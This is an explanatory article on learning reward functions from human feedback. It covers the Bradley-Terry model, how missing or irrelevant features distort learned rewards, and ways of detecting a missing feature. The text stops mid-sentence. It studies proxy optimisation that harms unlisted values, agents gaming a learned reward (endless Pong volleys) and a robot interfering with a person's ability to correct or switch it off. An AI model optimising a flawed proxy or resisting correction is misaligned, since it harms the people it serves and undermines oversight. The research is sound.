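# Learning What Matters Before Learning What Is Wanted: Features, Irrelevant Detail and Learned Rewards

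## How a reward is learned from human feedback

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods that use human feedback to infer a function that scores behaviour, called a reward function, and then look for behaviour that scores well. Researchers use it for tasks whose goal people recognise easily but struggle to define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings, but it is unclear what that formula should contain. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the same trouble with highway driving. Both drove competently, but neither believed he could write down how to weigh following distance against speed, lane changes and other factors.

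One alternative is to have the machine copy a human expert directly. On a highway, though, the traffic is different every time, so a path that suited one pattern of cars does not suit the next. A reward function can carry over to new situations because it scores even those that never came up in the teaching. How well it carries over depends on whether its inputs are the aspects of a situation that people care about.

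### The mug and the laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. The owner wants the arm to go round the laptop in case the coffee spills. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) used this example in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* and tried it on a real arm with seven degrees of freedom.

The *state* is everything that is true of the scene at one moment, in principle down to the atoms. Nobody has access to all of it, so the robot works from an *observation*, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles. In the experiments of Bobu and colleagues, the observation consisted of 27 position coordinates for the joints and objects, along with the orientation of the robot's hand. At each step the robot takes an action, such as a small turn of a joint. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and the robot's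 *policy* is the rule for choosing its next action from what it observes.

A *feature* is one measurable aspect of a situation on which a reward may depend. Bobu and colleagues define a laptop feature as max(0.3 − *d*, 0), where *d* is the horizontal distance in metres from the hand to the laptop. The feature is zero when that distance is 30 centimetres or more, and it rises to 0.3 when the hand is directly above the laptop. The hand's height does not affect it, which seems right because coffee can spill onto the laptop from any height. A second feature measures how far the mug tilts from upright, and a third is the height of the hand above the table.

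The full set of features for an observation is its *representation*, and the function that computes it is the *encoder*, written φ. An encoder can be a handful of formulas like the one above, or a neural network that outputs a vector of numbers with no obvious names. People have something like an encoder too. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of over a hundred robotics papers, describes the person watching the mug as attending to efficiency of movement, the angle of the mug and the distance to her belongings, and ignoring most of what she sees. Her judgment of the robot, the *true reward*, depends on her representation, while the *reward model*, the function fitted to her feedback, depends on the robot's representation.

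For an observation *o*, the learned reward is then

r(φ(o)),

and the total reward of a trajectory is the sum of r(φ(o)) over its steps. The notation separates two things a learner has to get right: which features to compute (φ), and how to combine them into one number (r). In the simplest case r is a weighted sum, so that combining means choosing one weight per feature. A neural network in the place of r can express far more complicated trade-offs. But Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the choice of features restricts the learnable rewards however powerful r is. If two situations have the same representation, r has to give them the same score.

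### From a comparison to a number

The owner can give feedback by demonstrating the task, pushing the arm aside while it moves, or watching two short clips and picking the better one. Comparing clips has become the standard method in much of the field, partly because it takes people little effort. Christiano and colleagues found that their raters gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

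To learn from a comparison, the system needs a model of how a reward turns into a choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let R(A) and R(B) be the total rewards of trajectories A and B. The probability that the person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches one as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

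In an example with invented numbers, the reward model currently scores each moment as −5 times the laptop feature minus 2 times the tilt. Trajectories A and B each have three moments. A goes around the laptop and tips the mug a little, while B goes straight over the laptop with the mug level.

| Trajectory | Distance to laptop (m) | Laptop feature, summed | Tilt, summed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
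| A, round the laptop | 0.40, 0.30, 0.35 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| B, over the laptop | 0.25, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.4 | 0 | −2.0 |

The difference is 1.2, and the logistic function of 1.2 is about 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that the owner picks A.

She does pick A. The system now measures how badly it predicted, using the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Here that is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. Had she picked B, the loss would have been −ln 0.23, about 1.46. Over a whole data set the loss is

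−Σ [ y log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) log P(B ≻ A) ],

where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if she chose B. A tie counts as one half.

Training adjusts the weights to lower this sum. After our single comparison, a gradient step (a change in the direction that reduces the loss fastest) moves each weight in proportion to the difference between A and B on the corresponding feature. With a step size of 1, the laptop weight goes from −5 to about −5.09 and the tilt weight from −2 to about −1.91. The predicted probability of A rises from 0.77 to 0.78.

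The owner would want the first of those changes. The second is odder, because it slightly lowers the penalty for a tilted mug, although she may dislike tilting as much as ever. She indicated only that A was better overall, but the update adjusted the weight of every feature on which the two trajectories differed. If the representation had also included the path's curvature, that feature would have gained some positive weight, since the route round the laptop bends more. Other comparisons can correct this if they vary the features separately. Bobu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for a single demonstration, which a robot could equally well attribute to a preference for upright cups or for curved movements.

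The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding a constant to the score of every moment doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero. People also make mistakes when the right answer is obvious, but the plain formula predicts almost none when the difference in reward is large. To account for these mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the example, this would lower the prediction from 0.77 to 0.74, and it would cap the prediction at 0.95 however large the difference in reward.

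Demonstrations can be modelled in the same way. Researchers usually assume that a person produces a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so better trajectories are more likely but poor ones are still possible. If the person has only two trajectories to choose from, this assumption gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

The method has changed little. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents it as the standard framework for learning from preferences, and *RENEW* (2026) applies the same formula and loss to a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Developers of language models fit reward models to comparisons between texts in much the same way.

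### Where the features come from

So far we have taken the laptop feature as given, but someone or something has to supply it. Researchers have done this in three ways.

The oldest approach is to choose the features by hand and learn only the weights. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of recovering a reward from observed behaviour, and for large state spaces they approximated the reward by a linear function. They also found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they call degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng built on this work with a reward of the form w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of *k* known features of the state and w holds the unknown weights. In a driving task, the features might include whether the car has just hit another or is in the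 middle lane.

They then noticed that they did not need the weights. Their method sums each feature over a drive, discounting later moments, and averages the sums over many drives. If the learner's averages are close to the expert's, the learner does about as well as the expert under *any* weights of bounded size, including the true ones. The number of demonstrations that suffices for this guarantee grows with the number of features *k*, in proportion to *k* log(2*k*/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. At δ = 0.05, going from 3 features to 64 multiplies that number by about 35. Fewer demonstrations may be enough in practice, but this upper bound shows why designers wanted short lists of features.

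However, short lists of features are hard to obtain. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot task much like ours, in which the arm has to hold a cup upright and avoid moving above electronics. The instruction can be written in one line, but the set-up used about 95 binary features: histograms of distances to objects, histograms of hand orientation, markers for which objects are electronic, and the direction of approach to the goal.

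The second way is to give a neural network raw observations and have it learn the features φ and the reward r together, from the same feedback. Christiano and colleagues showed that this works at a larger scale than anyone had reached before. Their raters compared clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per answer. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. For Atari games, the network received screen images and no hand-made features. Results there, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed, but the system learned substantially on most of the seven games. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior whose reward seems hard to write by hand.

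This approach requires less foresight from the designer but more data. The feedback has to determine both which features matter and how much, and an expressive network can fit a limited set of answers in many ways. Bobu and colleagues note in their 2024 review that robots which learn end to end from demonstrations can need thousands per task to perform well across varied conditions. It is also difficult to inspect such a network and find out which features it has used.

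The third approach first learns the encoder φ from some other source, then fits r to comparisons or demonstrations. *SIRL* (2023), short for similarity-based implicit representation learning, is a clear example, and it fits the reward on the encoder's output with the same Bradley–Terry model and cross-entropy loss as above. The other source may be unlabelled recordings, on which the network is trained to do a substitute task such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next observation. It may also be human input about the features themselves. In their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues had people teach features one at a time by guiding the arm, for instance from above the laptop outwards, and then fitted the weights from a few corrections or demonstrations.

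All three approaches have drawbacks. Hand-chosen features need little feedback and anyone can inspect them, but the designer must think of everything in advance. Raw input keeps everything the sensors pick up but requires far more feedback. A separate step for learning features can spare the person some of that feedback if the substitute task or extra teaching happens to pick out what she cares about. Otherwise, the designer has to choose the right substitute task instead of the right features. In one such case in the 2024 review, rewards built on well-taught features had about a third of the error of rewards learned from raw input, while those built on noisily taught features did no better than raw input. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the quality of the features at least as much as on the order of learning.

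### From a score to behaviour

Once the system has a reward model, it usually learns how to act through *reinforcement learning*, in which the policy tries out behaviour, receives scores from r(φ(o)), and shifts towards behaviour that raises the expected total. In practice, reward learning and policy training often alternate. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a cycle of collecting trajectories with the current policy, asking for preferences between pairs of them, refitting the reward, and improving the policy against it.

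The reward model is fitted to predict people's choices between trajectories they have compared, but reinforcement learning uses it to search for the trajectory with the highest score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this mismatch can lead to poor policies. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, so the reward model scored the rest without human feedback. The search for high scores also does not stay near the clips people compared, so an arm looking for the highest-scoring way past the laptop will try movements the owner was never shown.

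When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

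## What goes wrong when a relevant feature is missing

A representation is *sufficient* for a person's true reward if it keeps everything that the reward depends on. Formally, there must be a function g such that r*(s) = g(φ(o)) for every situation s, where r* is the true reward, φ is the representation, and *o* is the robot's observation of s. Two situations may then share a representation only if the person values them equally. Bobu and colleagues' 2024 review puts sufficiency first among the goals for a robot's representation. When a representation is not sufficient, the resulting error has a minimum size, as a short proof shows.

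### The smallest possible error

Suppose situations x and y have the same representation but their true rewards differ by D. Any reward learned from that representation gives both the same score c. Its errors on x and y add up to at least D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. The midpoint between the two true rewards minimizes the larger error, and it is wrong by exactly D/2 on both. This holds for any form of reward function and any amount of feedback, so a larger network or another thousand comparisons cannot bring the larger error below D/2.

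If the mug robot loses its laptop feature, it has only tilt and height. As in the earlier invented example, the owner's true reward is −5 times the laptop feature minus 2 times the tilt. An upright mug half a metre from the laptop has a reward of 0, and an upright mug at the same height directly above the laptop has a reward of −5 × 0.3 = −1.5. Tilt and height each have the same value in both situations, so any reward the robot could learn is off by at least 0.75 on one of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the owner picks the first situation over the second about 82% of the time. The robot predicts 50%, and more answers from her won't change that prediction.

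### Feedback lands on the features that are there

Without a feature for the laptop, the robot usually gets other things wrong too, because training adjusts whatever weights exist until they account for the feedback. The result would be tolerable if the robot were only indifferent to the laptop and sensible about everything else.

In the earlier example, the owner picks trajectory A, which avoids the laptop but has a summed tilt of 0.4, over the level trajectory B about 77% of the time. A robot that has only the tilt feature can fit this preference only through the tilt weight. If its data are many comparisons like this one, the loss is lowest when 0.4 × w = 1.2, which gives a tilt weight of +3, although the true weight is −2. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The robot has learned that the owner likes a tilted mug, and an arm that maximises this reward will tip the coffee out.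 Comparisons in which only the tilt varies would move the weight back towards −2, but the reward would still leave out the laptop.

The same thing happens when real people correct real robot arms. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot to keep it further from her body. The robot has no feature for that distance, so an ordinary learner treats the push as information about height above the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended this work and gave a similar example. A person kept turning a mug upright, but the robot's only feature was distance to the table, so the weight on that feature fluctuated until the arm's path oscillated.

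*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a small example in which a learner missing a relevant feature can do as badly as possible. Five cells lie in a row, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert walks to the right-hand end and then alternates between the two best cells. The learner's only feature indicates whether it is in the middle cell, and it looks for a policy that visits that cell as often as the expert does. Two deterministic policies fit equally well: the expert's, and one that walks to the left-hand end and alternates between the two worst cells. The learner's worst case would improve if the expert demonstrated a mediocre policy, such as alternating between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, because the mirror image of that policy is less harmful.

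Haug and colleagues also define a number for the danger, the *teaching risk*. Take the true reward to be a weighted sum of features and scale the weight vector w* to length 1. If the learner has some of these features and lacks the others, the teaching risk ρ is the length of the part of w* that falls on the missing ones. For the mug, with weights of −5 and −2, losing the laptop feature gives ρ = 5/√29, or about 0.93, while losing the tilt feature gives about 0.37. If the learner matches the expert perfectly on the features it has, its shortfall in true reward is at most

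ρ × ‖μ(expert) − μ(learner)‖,

where μ lists the expected discounted total of every true feature under a policy. A missing feature with a small weight can therefore do only limited harm, provided that the learner imitates the expert. The guarantee does not cover a system that optimises its own faulty reward beyond anything the expert did.

### When optimisation makes the omission worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied that second kind of system in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their theorem gives conditions under which optimising any *proxy*, a stand-in objective that covers only some of what a person values, eventually does more harm than good.

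The model has four parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which the person cares about. Her utility U is continuous and rises strictly with each of them.
- The attributes compete. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises strictly with each attribute, so that at the boundary more of one means less of another. Each attribute i also has a floor b_i below which it cannot fall.
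- The robot's proxy depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and rises strictly with each of those.
- The robot changes the world gradually through feasible states, until the proxy approaches the highest value it can have. The model assumes nothing else about the route.

If the process settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy has its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the slack to raise one in the proxy, and score higher.

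This alone need not be a disaster, since the floor may be acceptable. The main theorem applies when, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any level u, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, a sufficiently low floor for that attribute guarantees that optimisation ends with utility at or below u. (If the proxy never settles, utility at least keeps falling to such levels.) Conversely, without compactness, some proxy and some route avoid this outcome.

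An invented example meets all the conditions. Let x be the speed of delivery and y the clearance from the laptop, both measured from today's level, and let x + y ≤ 0, so that any gain in one requires a loss in the other. Let U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that both have diminishing returns. Today x = y = 0 and U = −2, the best achievable. A robot told only about speed raises x by lowering y to its minimum.

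| Floor for y | Final x | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| −3 | 3 | −20.1 |
| −5 | 5 | −148.4 |

The loss is finite for any one floor, but it has no limit because a lower floor always makes it larger. If the utility is instead U = x + y, the harm vanishes, because each unit of clearance lost adds a unit of speed that the owner values just as much. Compactness fails in that case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express the difference through *sensitivity*, the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. Compactness holds if U and C are sums of separate terms, C always rises at no less than some minimum rate, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

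The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. The same happens when any other pair of attributes is used as the proxy.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) complained that the result depends heavily on strict-increase assumptions that the paper hardly discusses. The complaint seems fair. If the short route across the desk does not pass the laptop, speed and clearance do not compete, and leaving clearance out of the reward does no harm. The model also makes a favorable assumption, that the proxy has the right sign on every attribute it includes. The reward learned by the robot that came to like tilted mugs did not meet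 even this condition. Another reviewer objected that the set-up assumes an agent able to do almost anything, while engineers build systems for narrow tasks and test their objectives.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) directly address very capable agents. They consider it unclear whether the scenarios in earlier work, including the paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, are easy to avoid. Their model measures how many bits of information about the true reward the designer conveys, whether through code or a data set of choices, instead of which attributes the designer omits. They give conditions under which almost any fixed objective defined on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, as when an untrained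 humanoid robot falls over. The result is again conditional, but it does not require anyone to identify the missing feature, and it covers rewards fitted to human comparisons.

### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. An increase in the proxy then also increases the person's utility, provided the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person would with the omitted ones fixed. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid disturbing many attributes that nobody has listed for it. A NeurIPS reviewer added that holding things constant can be harmful in a changing world. If the proxy leaves out the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back.

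The second remedy lets the person replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a trivial gain before she can react. The remedy therefore relies on the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only as far as its gains elsewhere require. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at the moment, improving it also improves true utility, as long as the world stays close to where it started. The person then chooses a new proxy and repeats. The robot must not change the world too fast for her to keep up or interfere with her ability to change the proxy. However, a reviewer pointed out that she needs to know U and C to find the most sensitive attributes, and if she knew U, she could have given it to the robot at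 the start.

The process converges to the best feasible state if both remedies are used together, U is concave and C is convex. At each step the person gives the robot the most and the least sensitive attributes and has it hold all the others fixed. Marklund and colleagues instead propose limiting the agent's capability. In their model, the right limit averts catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The recommender example fits this, since stopping early would have kept the initial gains.

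### Noticing that a feature is missing

Someone has to notice that the objective is incomplete before it can be updated. Haug and colleagues prove a result that suggests how a robot might notice this. Under a smoothness assumption, if the teaching risk is above zero, a perfect expert looks imperfect under every non-constant reward that the learner can express as a weighted sum of its features. Apparent mistakes by the person can therefore be a sign that a feature is missing.

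Bobu and colleagues built their 2020 method on this trace. They use the usual model of demonstrations, with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is a weighted sum of the robot's features with weights θ. The number β measures how closely the person seems to follow that cost. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she approaches perfection. Most methods fix β in advance. Here the robot infers β together with θ, keeping θ at length 1 because otherwise doubling the weights and halving β would change nothing. The rule is then:

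for every θ, if the most probable β is below a threshold ε, raise a flag.

If no setting of the weights makes the person look competent, the robot should consider that its features may be inadequate before it concludes that she is making mistakes. It can stop and ask, or it can ignore the input.

To test this, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability correctly spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

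Two further tests went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop, so it did not detect that a feature was missing. In the other test, the same participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked like poor attempts. Pooling all 12 demonstrations solved the second problem but only reduced the first.

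Corrections during a task need a faster calculation. When the person pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push changes its features, and then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same change. The estimate of β is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* the smallest equivalent one, k the number of dimensions of the robot's action space, and λ a weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, the two pushes nearly coincide, and β̂ is large. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little on the way, a much smaller push would have lowered it as far, so β̂ is small and she was probably after something else. The robot then updates its weights by

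θ_new = θ − α p (Φ_after − Φ_before),

where Φ_before and Φ_after are the features of the planned path before and after the push, and α is a step size. The factor p lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how plausible it is, given β̂, that the push concerned a feature the robot has. With p = 1 this is the standard update, and with p near 0 the robot learns almost nothing from the push. The researchers calibrated the link between β̂ and p on corrections from another 12 people, whose intentions they knew because they had assigned them.

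In a user study, 12 participants corrected either the height of a cup or its angle, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked the relevant feature. In those tasks, the new method brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than the standard update did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ detectably. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is about what one would expect, since the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not supply the missing feature.

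Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the approach. A richer set of features or a more flexible reward makes it more likely that some setting explains any given input. β then stays high even when a feature is missing, unless the input is plentiful and varied. A low β can also result from a wrong assumption about how people behave, so it doesn't establish that a feature is missing. The experiments used at most three features, a far smaller scale than that of a modern neural network.

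### Absent information and buried information

If the robot has flagged the problem correctly, the repair depends on whether the information about the laptop is gone or is present in a form that the reward function cannot use.

If the robot has no camera and no record of where the laptop is, no encoder can recover the laptop's position. Haug and colleagues therefore let their teacher add features to the learner, for example by fitting a car with another sensor. If the observation includes the laptop's position but the encoder drops it, switching to an encoder that keeps it is enough.

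The problem is harder to recognise when the representation contains everything needed. Suppose the robot has the coordinates of its hand and of the laptop, and its reward function is a weighted sum of them. Three hand positions lie on a line at the same height, one 40 centimetres to the left of the laptop, one directly above it, and one 40 centimetres to the right. Their true rewards are 0, −1.5 and 0. A weighted sum must give the middle position the average of the rewards it gives the outer two, so it is wrong by at least 0.75 for at least one position. This is the same minimum error as when the laptop was missing from the representation, but here a more flexible reward function can remove it, because the three positions have different representations and the D/2 argument does not apply.

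More flexible models need more feedback. Bobu and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards in their 2024 review. A person's representation is *recoverable* from the robot's if some function maps the robot's representation to the person's in every state. It is *easily* recoverable if a simple function can do this, and their formula requires a linear one. A camera image may well contain the distance from mug to laptop and so meet the first standard, but computing that distance from pixels takes a complicated function. A few dozen comparisons are far too few to learn such a function, and a robot trained on them may behave as if it could not see the laptop.

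To tell the cases apart, researchers can ask people to label the suspected feature directly and train a flexible model to predict the labels from the representation. If the model predicts them well, the representation contains the information. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have had too few labels.

Even when a feature is present and easy to use, the feedback may reveal little about it. For example, a person who struggles to control the angle of the robot's hand may give demonstrations that barely show how much the angle matters to her. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detect such features statistically, have the robot name them in plain language, and request demonstrations aimed at them. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than requesting demonstrations at random or collecting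 data passively. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to direct a person's attention when she compares trajectories. However, it assumes that the robot already has a set of candidate features, so the robot won't ask about the laptop if the laptop isn't in that set.

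## What makes a detail irrelevant

A designer could guard against missing features by giving the robot every feature it can compute. The representation would then include the laptop, but also the colour of the desk and the time on the wall clock, and the robot could mistakenly learn from the feedback to give weight to such details. Researchers call a representation *minimal* if it is sufficient and contains only what it needs to be sufficient. To build one, the designer has to decide which details are irrelevant, and researchers define irrelevance in several incompatible ways.

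### Five definitions and five hard cases

A detail of a situation could count as relevant because:

1. changing it, and nothing else, would change the true reward;
2. knowing it helps to predict future reward;
3. the agent can control it;
4. the person who judges the agent attends to it;
5. knowing it helps to predict that person's feedback.

The distance between the mug and the laptop is relevant by all five criteria. The owner cares about it and watches it, the arm controls it, and it helps predict her comparisons and future rewards.

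If the reward is a weighted sum, a feature meets the first definition when its weight is not zero. Merker and colleagues used this sense of irrelevance when they added four distractor objects to a simulated task with four relevant features and set the simulated person's weight on each distractor to zero. Ordinary training of a reward model relies on the fifth definition, because it can measure only what predicts the feedback. In harder cases, the definitions disagree about which features are relevant.

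A self-driving car cannot change a traffic light, but its passenger wants it to stop at red. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, warn that a representation built around what the car controls may leave out the colour of the light, so that the car drives through on red. They tested the idea in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. One encoder learned only to work out which action the player had taken between two frames. The player does not control the fruit, and the encoder failed to capture its position accurately. Agents that used this encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower scores than agents with a sufficient representation, and the gap grew when the researchers put randomly coloured circles in the background.

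Now suppose the mug robot runs on a battery. The owner judges only what happens to the coffee, so she values two moments equally if they differ only in battery charge. The charge still helps predict future reward, because an arm that loses power halfway across the desk delivers no coffee. But with clips only a second or two long, the charge would be almost no help in predicting which clip she prefers.

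The colour of fruit matters only in some tasks. A robot that packs apples needs to track colour if its owner sorts by ripeness, but not if she sorts by weight. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, point out that a representation meant for many tasks will always contain features irrelevant to the current one. They think this would be harmless if the features were unrelated, but real features are often correlated. If the redder apples also happen to be heavier, a robot learning to sort by weight may learn to rely partly on colour.

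An odourless gas leak is harder to classify. Suppose a kitchen robot has a gas sensor, but its owner smells nothing and approves of its route past the leaking stove. Her feedback doesn't reflect the gas, yet she would care about it more than anything else in the room if she knew. Whether the leak changes the true reward depends on whether that reward applies her standard to the facts or to what she notices. In most cases the two agree. The 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues gives them separate symbols. In it, r\* scores the state itself, and r_H, which approximates r\*, scores the person's representation of what she observes. The leak lowers r\* and leaves r_H unchanged. Since her feedback comes from r_H, a system that fits the feedback perfectly still learns nothing about the gas.

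The last case is the length of a language model's answers. If raters want thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, length will predict their choices even if they would be just as happy with the same content in fewer words. But when a user asks for a single sentence or a long essay, length is part of what she wants. Cutting an answer in half also usually removes some of its content, so anyone who applies the first definition has to say what stays fixed when the length changes.

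| Detail | Changes the true reward | Predicts future reward | Agent controls it | Judge attends to it | Predicts feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Battery level | no | yes | yes | no | hardly |
| Colour of fruit | in some tasks | in some tasks | no | in some tasks | in some tasks, or by coincidence |
| Odourless gas leak | yes, on the facts | yes, on the facts | perhaps | no | no |
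| Length of an answer | on some requests | on some requests | yes | sometimes | often |

Control is the poorest guide to what a reward model should contain. It excludes the traffic light and includes details such as the music in the car, which the driver chooses but which has no bearing on the driving. Attention and feedback both leave out the gas leak. Feedback can also mislead about length, although a stricter version of the feedback definition helps. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which deals with reward models for text, treats a factor as spurious if it adds no information about the reward once the relevant factors are known. Length would be spurious on this test if thoroughness explained all of its predictive power. To find out, researchers need answers whose length doesn't match their thoroughness.

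A reward model should aim for the first definition, with the reward judged on the facts. Predicting future reward is a separate task for the policy.

### What a reward needs and what a policy needs

Rakelly and colleagues define two standards for acting well that correspond to sufficiency for a reward. Let π\*(s) be the best policy's choice of action in state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Then φ is

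- π\*-sufficient if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂);
- Q\*-sufficient if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a.

The standard for Q\* is stricter. An agent that knows the value of every action can pick the best one, but two states can share a best action and differ in how much that action is worth. Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates these values, is guaranteed to converge to the best policy under the stricter standard but not under the looser one.

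A representation can be sufficient for the reward and still fail both standards. Rakelly and colleagues prove this with a small example. Two states have the same immediate reward, but action 0 leads to a prize in one and action 1 leads to it in the other. A representation that merges the two states predicts the immediate reward perfectly, but the agent can't tell which action to take. With the merged states, the agent earned half of the best possible return. Similarly, a model can score the mug's route without the battery charge, but a planner that ignores the charge may leave the mug stranded.

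A detail can also matter to the reward but not to the policy. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, describe someone who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The weather affects how much light comes in, so a correct reward must depend on it. But opening the curtain is the best action whatever the weather, so the policy doesn't need to depend on it.

Wang and colleagues give a condition under which ignoring such a factor is safe. Let x be the part of the world that the agent can influence and y a part that evolves on its own, without affecting x. If the reward is a sum r_x + r_y, with one term for each part, then

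Q\*(x, y, a) = Q_x(x, a) + V_y(y),

where V_y is the reward that y is expected to bring in future. V_y is the same for every action, so it never changes which one is best. The traffic light does not meet the condition, because the reward for driving on depends on the colour, and Wang and colleagues themselves say that a driver cannot ignore it. Strictly, the curtain doesn't meet it either. Light through a window is closer to a product of weather and opening than to a sum, although opening the curtain is still the best choice.

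In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove, under assumptions about the causal structure, that the smallest set of variables sufficient for learning a policy contains everything with a causal path to future reward, whether or not the agent controls it. They therefore dispute the conclusion that a policy needs only what is both controllable and relevant to reward. Their example is a driver who has to adapt to the weather and to other cars, which may yield or block her when she cuts in. They also consider it too restrictive to assume that x and y evolve independently.

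Their objection to the independence assumption seems right for driving, but their set is not always the smallest. In the additive case, it includes y because y has a path to the reward, even though no decision depends on y. The two standards of Rakelly and colleagues explain much of the disagreement, since dropping y preserves the best action but loses the exact value of Q\*. Wang and colleagues can drop y because they also split the reward and train the policy on r_x alone.

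The difference affects learning from comparisons too. If the owner compares two clips from the same sunny afternoon and the weather adds the same amount to both, the weather's effect cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If one clip is sunny and the other gloomy, the effect no longer cancels, and a model without a weather feature will attribute her preference to something else.

A reward model and a policy can use different representations. In the experiments in *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), every policy received the exact state of the simulated world, and only the reward had to rely on images. If the two share an encoder, it has to keep information about the battery for one of them and, in some cases, about the weather for the other.

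### An objective for matching the person's representation

The formal goal in Bobu and colleagues' 2024 review is based on attention and requires the robot's representation to match the person's. The review lists four desiderata: the representation should capture every relevant aspect of the task, leave out irrelevant ones, take the person little time and effort to teach, and be interpretable to people.

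The review combines most of this in one objective, which scores how well a robot's representation φ_R matches a person's representation φ_H:

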